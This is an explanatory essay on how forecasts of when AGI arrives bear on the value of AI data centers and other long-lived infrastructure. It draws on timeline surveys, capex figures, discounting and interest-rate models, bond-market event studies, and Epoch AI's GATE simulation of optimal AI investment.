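# AI Timelines and Large Infrastructure: How Beliefs About When AGI Arrives Shape What Gets Built

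## AI timelines, construction times and the scale of the buildout

Data centers, power plants and chip factories take years to build and then need more years to earn back their cost. Companies are now building on a very large scale to supply artificial intelligence with compute, the chips and computing capacity that train and run AI models. A data center approved today will open in one to five years, and its revenue will depend partly on what AI can do by then. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, will arrive range from next year to past 2050.

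The planner of a data center has to decide whether to commit to the project before knowing when AGI will arrive. If it arrives during construction, the site may open too late for the work that justified it, or it may open to customers willing to pay very high prices for compute. If it arrives twenty years after opening, the first chips will have been retired long before, and revenue from ordinary customers will have had to cover the site's costs in the meantime.

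### Four investment terms

A hypothetical bakery can illustrate three investment terms. Lead time is the time from the decision to build an asset until it is in use. If a baker decides in January to open a second shop and sells the first loaf there in September, the lead time is eight months, most of which may be spent on the lease and permits. Asset life is the number of years an asset earns enough to be worth running. It can end before the asset breaks, for example when an old oven burns so much gas that the baker would save money by replacing it. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power plants. The baker's spending on an oven is capex, but spending on flour isn't, because the flour is used up within a day.

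Net present value (NPV) is the sum of a project's future receipts and costs, each reduced for how far off it is. The reduction reflects the fact that money in hand could be earning interest in the meantime. With a cost C today, receipts of R in each of n years, and a yearly discount rate r:

NPV = −C + R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … + R/(1 + r)ⁿ

Suppose the oven costs $50,000 and brings in $10,000 a year after flour and wages, and the baker discounts at 5%. Over seven years the receipts are worth $57,864 today, so the NPV is about $7,900 and the oven is worth buying. If the oven lasts only five years, the receipts are worth $43,295 and buying it leaves the baker about $6,700 worse off. The date of AGI matters to a data center's NPV because it can change both the yearly receipts and the number of years they last.

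### Timelines as distributions

For planning purposes, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. People usually reduce this to a single year, such as the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%. An 80% interval runs from the year by which the chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%. AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive very late, so the distribution has a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode.

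Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AGI early. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050. A builder who planned for such AI to arrive by 2028 would be planning for something Kokotajlo thought unlikely.

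Ord also divides this distribution by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. If a hypothetical data center opens in January 2029, as the current term ends, and its first chips have an asset life of four years, there is a 28% chance that AGI arrives before the opening, a 35% chance that it arrives while those chips are running, and a 37% chance that it arrives after they are retired. A plan that pays off only if AGI arrives while the first chips are running would fail about two times in three, even though that case is close to the most likely of the three.

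Ord's own distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has the same shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He means AI that changes civilization, and his rough test is that it could take over the world if its goals were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He puts about a 1 in 5 chance on its arrival within five years, so a site with a five-year lead time has about a 4 in 5 chance of opening before transformative AI arrives.

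Ord argues for a wide range of dates because well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone with a narrow range must think that many equally good judges are simply wrong. Most of those judges also have wide distributions. He adds that a wide range doesn't entitle a government minister to plan only for the date that suits them, just as a mayor may not ignore a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. This seems right, but disagreement justifies a wide range only until better evidence appears, and in November 2026 one group decided that such evidence had appeared.

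Here, "short timelines" means that AGI will arrive within about five years, and "long timelines" that it will arrive after about ten. Before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline could mean ten to twenty years, as Ord notes, citing the policy researcher Helen Toner.

### What the forecasters are dating

The November evidence came from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got unusual access to the company to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research there. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the newest forecast from the AI Futures Project, discussed the assessment's implications. According to the update, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising,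 and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

They now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. The Kokotajlo distribution that Ord printed gave this second milestone a 27% chance by 2028, so the 28% in the data center example no longer reflects what Kokotajlo believes.

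Outsiders can't check the central estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. Their forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but builders would have to cope with one if it happened. Three months earlier, in the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave a 20% chance that even an AI good enough to replace a leading company's software engineers would not exist by January 2035. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shift goes in the right direction but puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if 2027 passes uneventfully.

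The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. The institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at predicting events) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

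These forecasts are conditional. Multiplying them by the probability that the condition is met gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050. This calculation is rough because the inputs are medians across a panel.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, but not all of it. An automated researcher could be used in only one laboratory, at any cost, and be useless to a law firm, whereas the institute's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and convincing to a majority of the panel. But on ability alone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the higher bar, since it must beat the top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The AI Futures forecasters still give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. For definitions to explain that difference, getting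 from the laboratory to an affordable product would have to take more than a decade. Much of the remaining gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and from the panel having answered six months before METR reported.

Other surveys show the same mixture of differing definitions and real disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and then checked by researchers, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. But the report adds that people with similar training who work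 in the same organization and look at the same data still come to very different conclusions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, points out that the AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires robotics, which lags, but not long independent work, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

A builder therefore has to work out which event would change its revenue. An automated researcher might multiply one developer's demand for compute while most businesses carried on as before. A utility counting on demand from thousands of firms depends on the later event, when those firms actually start buying.

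Recent track records somewhat favor the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates slightly earlier, but it is weak evidence about 2040, because forecasting the next 18 months is a different skill from forecasting that far ahead.

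### How much companies are spending, and who decides

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capex in 2026, according to company guidance compiled on October 30 in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Google for $195–205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for $135–145 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, mostly on chips and server sites. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion from July because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so long lead times can limit spending even when money is available. With Oracle included, capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025 and is projected to reach $800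 billion or more in 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). He estimates that the current pipeline of US projects would take about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroad, electrification or highway booms took. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

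No single planner decides all this. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide how much compute they want and how soon. They mostly get it through the cloud companies, which build or lease the sites and whose credit makes the financing possible. Some firms do both jobs, and their leaders have dates in mind: Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). (He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so his date isn't a pure forecast.)

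Utilities decide whether to build the substations and power lines. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as about 170,000 average American households, and a one-gigawatt campus is five times that size and costs roughly $41 billion. Governments grant permits and set security rules. They could also slow AI development, which would delay the AGI date everyone else is planning around.

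Lenders matter more than they did a year ago because capital spending now exceeds the cash coming in. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion in cash left after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to the Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Banks, private credit funds and property investors increasingly finance or own the sites that the cloud companies use.

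The company with the firmest view about AGI may be a tenant, while someone else owns the building and carries the debt. A developer that rents compute for three years cares mostly about the chance of AGI before 2030. A lender waiting twenty years for repayment must consider the whole probability distribution of arrival dates, including the long tail of late ones. The two could assign the same probability to every date and still disagree about whether to build.

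## How an arrival date changes the value of a project

The baker's oven brought in the same amount every year, so a single sum gave its net present value. A data center's yearly earnings may change sharply once AGI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. Call the arrival date T. For each possible T, a planner can estimate what the project would earn before that date and after it, and then average over all the dates, weighting each by its probability:

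V = E[B(T) + A(T)] − C

C is the cost of building. B(T) is what the project earns between its opening and T, and A(T) is what it earns between T and its retirement, both discounted to today. E, the expected value, is the probability-weighted average. B(T) is zero if AGI arrives before the project opens, and A(T) is zero if AGI arrives after the project retires.

Beliefs about T affect this sum through the chance that the project opens in time, its earnings after arrival, and the interest rate investors use for discounting.

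### Opening before AGI arrives

Some projects are useful only if they are finished before AGI arrives. Suppose such a project has a lead time of L and delivers its whole benefit on completion. Its expected benefit is then the benefit it would have in a world without AGI, multiplied by P(T > L), the probability that the time T until AGI arrives is longer than L.

In his Forethought essay, Ord does this calculation for a book. One takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish, and then to have an effect. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive by then, so the book keeps 80% of the benefit he would otherwise expect. His median arrival date is 2038, so a project that needed twelve years would keep about half.

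The risk of not finishing in time reduces a project's expected benefit but not its cost, which the builder pays either way. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would bring in $120 million. If it has an 80% chance of finishing in time, its expected receipts fall to $96 million, and a $20 million profit becomes an expected loss of $4 million. A book that costs little and might do a lot of good would still be worth writing after a 20% cut in its expected benefit, but infrastructure with a thin margin may not be worth building.

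A data center earns money every year it runs, so valuing it means multiplying each year's receipts by the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived. If the risk of arrival is the same every year, this works almost exactly like raising the discount rate. A 1 in 5 chance of arrival over five years is about 4.4% a year, which would turn a 3% discount rate into 7.7%.

Few data centers fit this case completely, though. A power plant that opens a year after AGI can still sell electricity, and customers will presumably still want computing. For most infrastructure, earnings after AGI arrives matter more than whether the project opens before it.

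### A campus that needs a 9% chance of AGI

Suppose the chips in Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion one-gigawatt campus last five years, and the campus earns $7 billion a year before AGI and $30 billion a year after it. These earnings are invented, as are the variations on them below, and the example ignores discounting and whatever the site is worth after the five years. If AGI doesn't arrive in that time, the campus earns $35 billion and loses $6 billion overall. If AGI arrives at the end of the second year, the campus earns $14 billion before it and $90 billion after it, for a gain of $63 billion.

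Let p be the probability that AGI arrives at the end of year two, and suppose that otherwise it comes too late to help. The builder breaks even when

63p = 6(1 − p)

so p is 6/69, or about 9%. A builder could think that AGI will probably not arrive while the chips are running and still be right to build.

Each additional year before AGI arrives lowers the result by $23 billion, because the campus brings in $7 billion that year instead of $30 billion. If AGI arrived at the end of year four, the project would still gain $17 billion. The best outcome is for AGI to arrive before the campus opens, since the campus would then bring in $30 billion in each of the five years, for a gain of $109 billion. For a project that has to finish before AGI arrives, such an early arrival would be the worst outcome.

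Now suppose that once AGI exists, better chips or algorithms reduce the campus's earnings to $3 billion a year. If AGI arrives at the end of year two, the campus earns $14 billion in the first two years and $9 billion in the last three, and the builder loses $18 billion. The campus also loses money without AGI, so no probability of AGI would justify building it, and a shorter timeline would make the project look worse. The builder therefore needs to estimate what old compute will be worth after AGI, as well as when AGI will arrive.

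### What old compute is worth after AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a skeptical forecast, distinguishes things that AGI replaces, which should become cheap, from AGI itself and the things it needs, which should become expensive. Chips that can run AGI are among the things it needs. If a set of chips can do an hour of a lawyer's work in an hour, a customer might pay closer to the lawyer's fee than to today's price for a chatbot.

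Wachter and Wachter (2026) formalize this argument in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its capital, such as chips and buildings, and on its productivity. A boom multiplies productivity but leaves the stock of capital unchanged, so an additional unit of capital becomes more valuable and firms rush to invest. They infer from the investment that five large US technology companies are likely to make in 2027 that the current boom has multiplied the sector's productivity by about 2.7. If capital's share of output were one third, a common textbook figure, a jump of that size would nearly double the extra output from one more unit of capital.

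In the same model, firms keep building until the return on one more unit falls back to the cost of owning it, which is depreciation plus the return investors require. An old campus therefore earns a premium only until competitors open enough new ones. If chips and grid connections are scarce, that could take years, which is a large part of a chip's life but a small part of a building's.

The model also applies the jump in productivity to old and new equipment alike. This assumption fits a better algorithm that any recent chip can run, but not a better chip, which helps only the company that buys it. New hardware has already made buildings obsolete once. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, traditional server racks often drew 5–10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can draw well above 100, and many existing data centers couldn't house them without extensive retrofits. If AGI speeds up chip design,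 today's campuses could become obsolete too, although manufacturing the new chips would still require factories that take years to build.

A better algorithm doesn't necessarily help the owner of old chips either. If it halves the compute a task needs, the campus can do twice as many tasks, but its revenue rises only if the price of a task falls by less than half. That depends on how much more work customers want at the lower price. Wachter and Wachter mention a limiting case in which AI's output is useful only in combination with physical work, so growth from AI eventually stalls. A campus would then be producing more and more output when customers already had enough.

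AI developers' own research chips are another possible source of competition. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that uses 50% of its compute to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Once AI reaches the top of the model's capability scale, the lab no longer needs the 50% it used for capability research. If those chips can serve customers immediately, the customers' share rises to 95%. Otherwise, it stays at 45% and half the lab's compute goes unused.

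Gan finds support for both cases in a filing by Anthropic. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to any use, and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. But it warns that it may end up holding leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. The amounts could be large, since one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers.

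Redeployment would be good for customers but less good for other owners of compute, because the freed chips would compete with theirs. In Gan's baseline, the value of customer services grows with the square root of their quantity, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. If that rule applied to compute alone, raising the supply from 45 to 95 would lower the value of the last unit by about 31%.

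Earnings seem more likely to be high in the first year or two after AGI than ten years after it, because new campuses, new chips and freed research compute all take time to reach the market. For five-year chips, a short period of scarcity may be enough. The table applies several patterns of earnings to the $41 billion campus, with AGI again arriving at the end of year two.

| Earnings after AGI | Result if AGI arrives at the end of year two | Probability of AGI needed to break even |
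|---|---|---|
| $30 billion every year | Gain of $63 billion | 9% |
| $30 billion for one year, then $3 billion | Gain of $9 billion | 40% |
| $9 billion every year | Zero | 100% |
| $3 billion every year | Loss of $18 billion | None is high enough |

A builder who can't choose between the first row and the last can give each a probability. If they are equally likely, the campus breaks even at a 21% chance of AGI. If the $30 billion case has only a 25% chance, breaking even takes a 73% chance of AGI. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. That is well above the 9% needed if the $30 billion case is certain, but just below 21%, even if the campus could open today. Doubt about the value of old compute would therefore matter as much to him as doubt about the date.

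### How expected growth could raise the discount rate

A dollar due in 30 years is worth 41 cents today at a discount rate of 3%, and 6 cents at 10%. When the rate rises from 3% to 10%, an asset that earns a level income for 30 years, as a power plant might, loses about half its present value, while chips that earn a level income for five years lose only 17%. Discounting still matters for the campus, because the builder pays up front and earns the most in the final years. In the original version of the example, the break-even probability rises from 9% without discounting to 15% at a rate of 3%, and to 31% at 10%.

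Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors came to expect transformative AI, interest rates would rise by this much or more. They start from the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures impatience, or how much less people care about next year than this one, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have little reason to save for it and good reason to borrow against it, so lenders can charge higher interest.

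With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, which Chow and colleagues describe as close to the level in rich countries at the time. They define transformative AI as technology that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and call it aligned if it does what people intend. Growth of 30% would give an interest rate of 31%. This figure depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. With σ at 2, the same growth gives 16%.

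An expected catastrophe also pushes rates up. People who think AI may kill everyone have less reason to save for a future they may not see, which has the same effect in the formula as greater impatience. Investors should therefore demand a high rate on a 30-year loan whether they expect AGI to go very well or very badly.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds competition for wealth. In its model, AI takes over the work that people do for wages, and households that are richer when this happens control a larger share of the AI labor. Competition for that share raises one-year interest rates to 10–16% before transformative AI arrives, compared with about 3% without the competition. Returns on productive capital don't rise with interest rates, because households accept a lower return on wealth that also gives them a share of the AI labor. A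 builder in this model would pay more to borrow without necessarily earning more from the project.

### Reading timelines off bond prices

If expecting transformative AI raises interest rates, then low rates might mean that investors don't expect it. In the forum post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

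A third possibility is that investors are unsure. Using the numbers above, suppose they see a 50% chance that growth jumps from 1% to 30% in ten years and a 50% chance that it never does. A 30-year bond would pay more than 20% a year if they were certain of the jump, and 2% if they were certain it would never happen. At even odds, it pays only about 4.4%. The bond's price is the average of its values in the two cases, and nearly all of that average comes from the case without a jump, in which bondholders will still need the money. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of an early boom, but much weaker evidence that they think one is unlikely.

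Chow and colleagues recognize this effect. In a version of their formula that allows for uncertainty, greater variance in growth lowers the interest rate, so news that raises both expected growth and uncertainty could move rates either way. They also list cases in which even a boom that people were sure would happen wouldn't raise rates. If people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbors, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. If inventions keep giving people new things to want, an additional dollar stays valuable however rich they become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so faster growth need not raise rates as the model predicts. None of these objections affects the prediction that a higher risk of extinction raises rates.

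The paper also finds, in two sets of data, that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. For countries such as the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly from inflation-linked bonds, which pay a return on top of inflation. For a wider set of 89 countries, they subtracted professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. But the differences in growth are far smaller than a jump to 30%, so the data are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

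### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines how US government bonds behaved around AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If a release makes people expect faster growth, the simple theory predicts that yields, the yearly returns that bonds offer, will rise.

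Long-term bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. The declines usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the official release date, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some of the models.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. When they measured changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, and corrected for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced a result this extreme about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%.

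They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for AGI earlier or later around each one. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, with p-values of 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one, but showed no clear change around the 13 that pushed it back. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a lasting reaction to either group, which is surprising if investors were learning how profitable AI would be.

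In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, yields fall when investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome is less likely. Each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or roughly 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this seems surprisingly large and consider other explanations. The gains from AI may go mainly to people who own shares, so that people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. Maresca's second model, from 2026, works this way, and in it AI progress lowers interest rates. The gains may instead go to rich households that save much of their income and put part of it into bonds. Faster growth might also make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default barely changed around the releases.

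One natural explanation, that AI makes new investment more profitable, fits the evidence poorly. More profitable investment should make companies want to borrow more, which should push interest rates up.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found the same decline in yields around releases of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points. For both kinds together, the effect was much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero, so the result depends partly on which releases the researcher counts.

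The tests suggest that AI news reaches even investors who hold no AI assets. They don't show when those investors expect AGI, or whether they think it will make them richer. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, points out a more basic limit. Money has no value to its owner after human extinction or in a world so rich that everyone can have anything. Both prospects affect bond prices in the same way, so the prices can't reveal which one investors expect.

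### Which rate applies to an AI campus

Wachter and Wachter infer expectations from companies' spending instead of from bonds, and get a much more optimistic answer. They assume that companies invest only if they expect at least to break even. To explain the current surge in capital spending, along with industry forecasts and share prices, their model requires expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of uncertainty. In this model, overbuilding out of rivalry or error would look the same as well-founded optimism, so the result isn't independent evidence that building is wise.

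If 7% growth were certain, the values of ρ and σ used above would give a real interest rate of 8%. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people facing so much uncertainty also want safe savings. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points. Bond yields can therefore be low even when investors have high hopes for AI, and a campus could face a much higher discount rate while the government's borrowing costs hardly change.

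*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that the adjustment for AI assets might lower the return investors require rather than raise it. Investors usually demand a high return on assets that do well only when everything else does well. But if AGI takes away many people's incomes, a share in an AI company pays out when its owner needs the money most. Investors may then accept a low return on it, as they do on insurance.

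A planner can account for how rich the owner expects to be after AGI by weighting the dollars that arrive then. In the original campus example, suppose the owner expects AGI to make them rich anyway, and so values each of those dollars at 50 cents. The gain if AGI arrives at the end of year two shrinks from $63 billion to $18 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 9% to 25%. If the owner expects to be poorer after AGI and values each dollar at $1.50, the break-even probability falls to about 5%. A founder whose fortune already depends on AI might use the lower weight, while a pension fund whose members could lose their jobs to AGI might use the higher one.

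## How much to invest if automation is near, and how spending moves the date

In the campus example, the builder had to guess when AGI would arrive and could not change the date, which is roughly true of a single campus. But AI developers need compute to train better systems, so the date depends partly on total spending on compute. Anyone deciding how large the whole buildout should be also has to decide how much to pay for AGI to arrive sooner.

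*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from the research organization Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, describes a simulation of the world economy called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Users enter an estimate of how much compute it would take to automate every task that people do for pay, which is a higher bar than AGI because it includes physical work. The model then calculates how much to spend each year and when full automation follows.

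### From investment to automation and back

Investment first buys effective compute, which is physical computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a better algorithm does the same job with half the operations, effective compute doubles. Call effective compute C and software efficiency S. Leaving aside a limit on how much heat computers can release, C changes according to

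yearly change in C = (growth rate of S) × C − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

Here I is yearly investment in new chips, and H is the computing capacity that a dollar of chips provides. The first term covers better software, which improves every chip already running. The second term subtracts the 30% of capacity that fails or becomes obsolete each year. Better hardware appears only in the third term, because it doesn't improve existing chips.

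Buying chips quickly costs more than buying them slowly, because factories and suppliers need time to expand. At Epoch's default settings, expanding the stock of chips at a rate of 50% a year costs 3.75 times as much per chip as expanding it very gradually. At 100% a year, each chip costs ten times as much, so 90% of the spending is a premium for speed.

Training compute then determines what share of tasks AI can do. The share starts at 10% and stays there until training compute reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. It then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase, until AI can do everything at about 3 × 10³⁶. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵. Letting a trained system work for longer on a hard task can substitute for up to about 300 times more training, but most of the increase has to come from more chips and better software. The requirement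 for full automation is a guess based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch lets users set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, and much of the disagreement about timelines is about this number.

Automation raises output by adding "digital workers". Their number on any task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. But tasks depend on each other, as when a company with unlimited software engineers still needs someone to lay cables. The model represents this with a standard formula from economics:

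effective labor = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the number of people and digital workers doing task i, and ρ is −0.65 by default. Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the fewest workers limit effective labor. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantities and nobody changed jobs, effective labor would rise only by a factor of 2.9. If AI did 90% of them, it would rise by a factor of about 35. The largest gains therefore come when few tasks still need people.

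Finally, the additional output pays for more chips and research, and the process repeats. An imaginary "social planner" divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner tries to make people as well off as possible over time, discounting future well-being at about 5% a year.

### Why the planner would have spent $25 trillion in 2025

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. To explain the figure, the paper points out that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI could capture under full automation. If automated work were worth $50 trillion a year, having it six months earlier would be worth $25 trillion. If full automation were ten years away, then at a 5% annual discount rate the same spending would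 have to bring it forward by about ten months to break even.

This comparison explains the scale of the result, but the planner's gain is the value of the additional work that a growing population of digital workers could do. That might be less than $50 trillion a year at first and far more later. If AI did exactly the work that people do now, the $50 trillion would pass from workers to the owners of AI, which would attract a private investor but leave the world as a whole no richer.

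Most of the spending also comes long before the benefit. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, describes resources moving from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centers while AI still adds little to output. A planner accountable to no one can spend this early, but a company with lenders to repay would find it much harder.

Actual spending is far below this level. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are on track for capital spending of $800 billion or more in 2026, about 3% of what the planner would have spent in 2025. The technical paper put the AI industry's spending on compute at roughly $200 billion in 2024, so spending may quadruple between 2024 and 2026.

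### When the planner doubts that AI can do everything

The default planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each additional task. The model's optional uncertainty add-on removes some of this foresight. The planner considers several curves that link compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves are identical at first, then level off at different heights, except for one that continues to 100%. The planner gives each curve a probability and chooses the spending that does best on average. Once AI can do a larger share of tasks than a curve allows, the planner drops that curve and scales up the probabilities of the others.

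Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the planner sees a 40% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 60%, and a 30% chance that it reaches 100%. While AI can do less than 30% of tasks, no observation can distinguish these cases. If AI passes 30%, the planner rules out the first case and gives the other two a probability of 50% each. If it passes 60%, only full automation remains. The planner has to make the early investments, which are enormous in this model, before any evidence arrives.

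In one scenario, Potlogea and Ho assumed equal chances that automation stops at 30% of tasks or reaches 100%. They also lowered the returns to research, because competitors can copy a company's discoveries. Together, these changes cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. Lowering the returns to research had barely changed investment on its own, so most of the drop seems to come from uncertainty about how far automation will go.

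A 50% chance that most work can never be automated therefore reduces early investment by a little over a third. The reduction isn't larger because the possible gain is much bigger than the possible loss, which is also why the campus needed only a 9% chance of AGI.

The add-on leaves out much of the uncertainty a real builder faces. Its curves differ in where automation stops, but they all rise at the same rate until then. The planner can therefore be unsure whether full automation will happen, but always knows how much compute it would take. Epoch excluded curves with other slopes because the data would rule them out almost immediately. Full automation is also always possible in the simulation, so the planner's caution always turns out to be a mistake. Someone who thinks AGI could come in 2028 or 2060 would have to run the model several times with different compute requirements, and would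 still have to decide how much to spend before knowing which run was right.

### Objections to the $25 trillion result

Epoch AI doesn't offer the figure as advice. In its launch post, it calls a similar default result, nearly $20 trillion a year, unrealistic, and recommends using the model to understand how investment and automation interact rather than to predict amounts. Its guide to the interactive version says that the outputs aren't Epoch's forecasts and that some could be calculation errors. According to Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the model has over forty parameters and finds its answers by a "clunky" method. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a later post for Epoch, Edelman and Ho (2025) wrote that the model "(dubiously)" makes investing $25 trillion the best choice.

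The default run also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. Potlogea and Ho consider this growth extremely unlikely too. Actual growth in 2027 will be a weak test of the model, because the forecast assumes the world has already spent what the planner would have spent.

If the planner is right, investors are passing up a very large opportunity. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that they are, but also list reasons investors might hold back. Governments could restrict AI or tax its profits heavily, and automating physical work could cost more than the model assumes. Investors may also have noticed something the model gets wrong.

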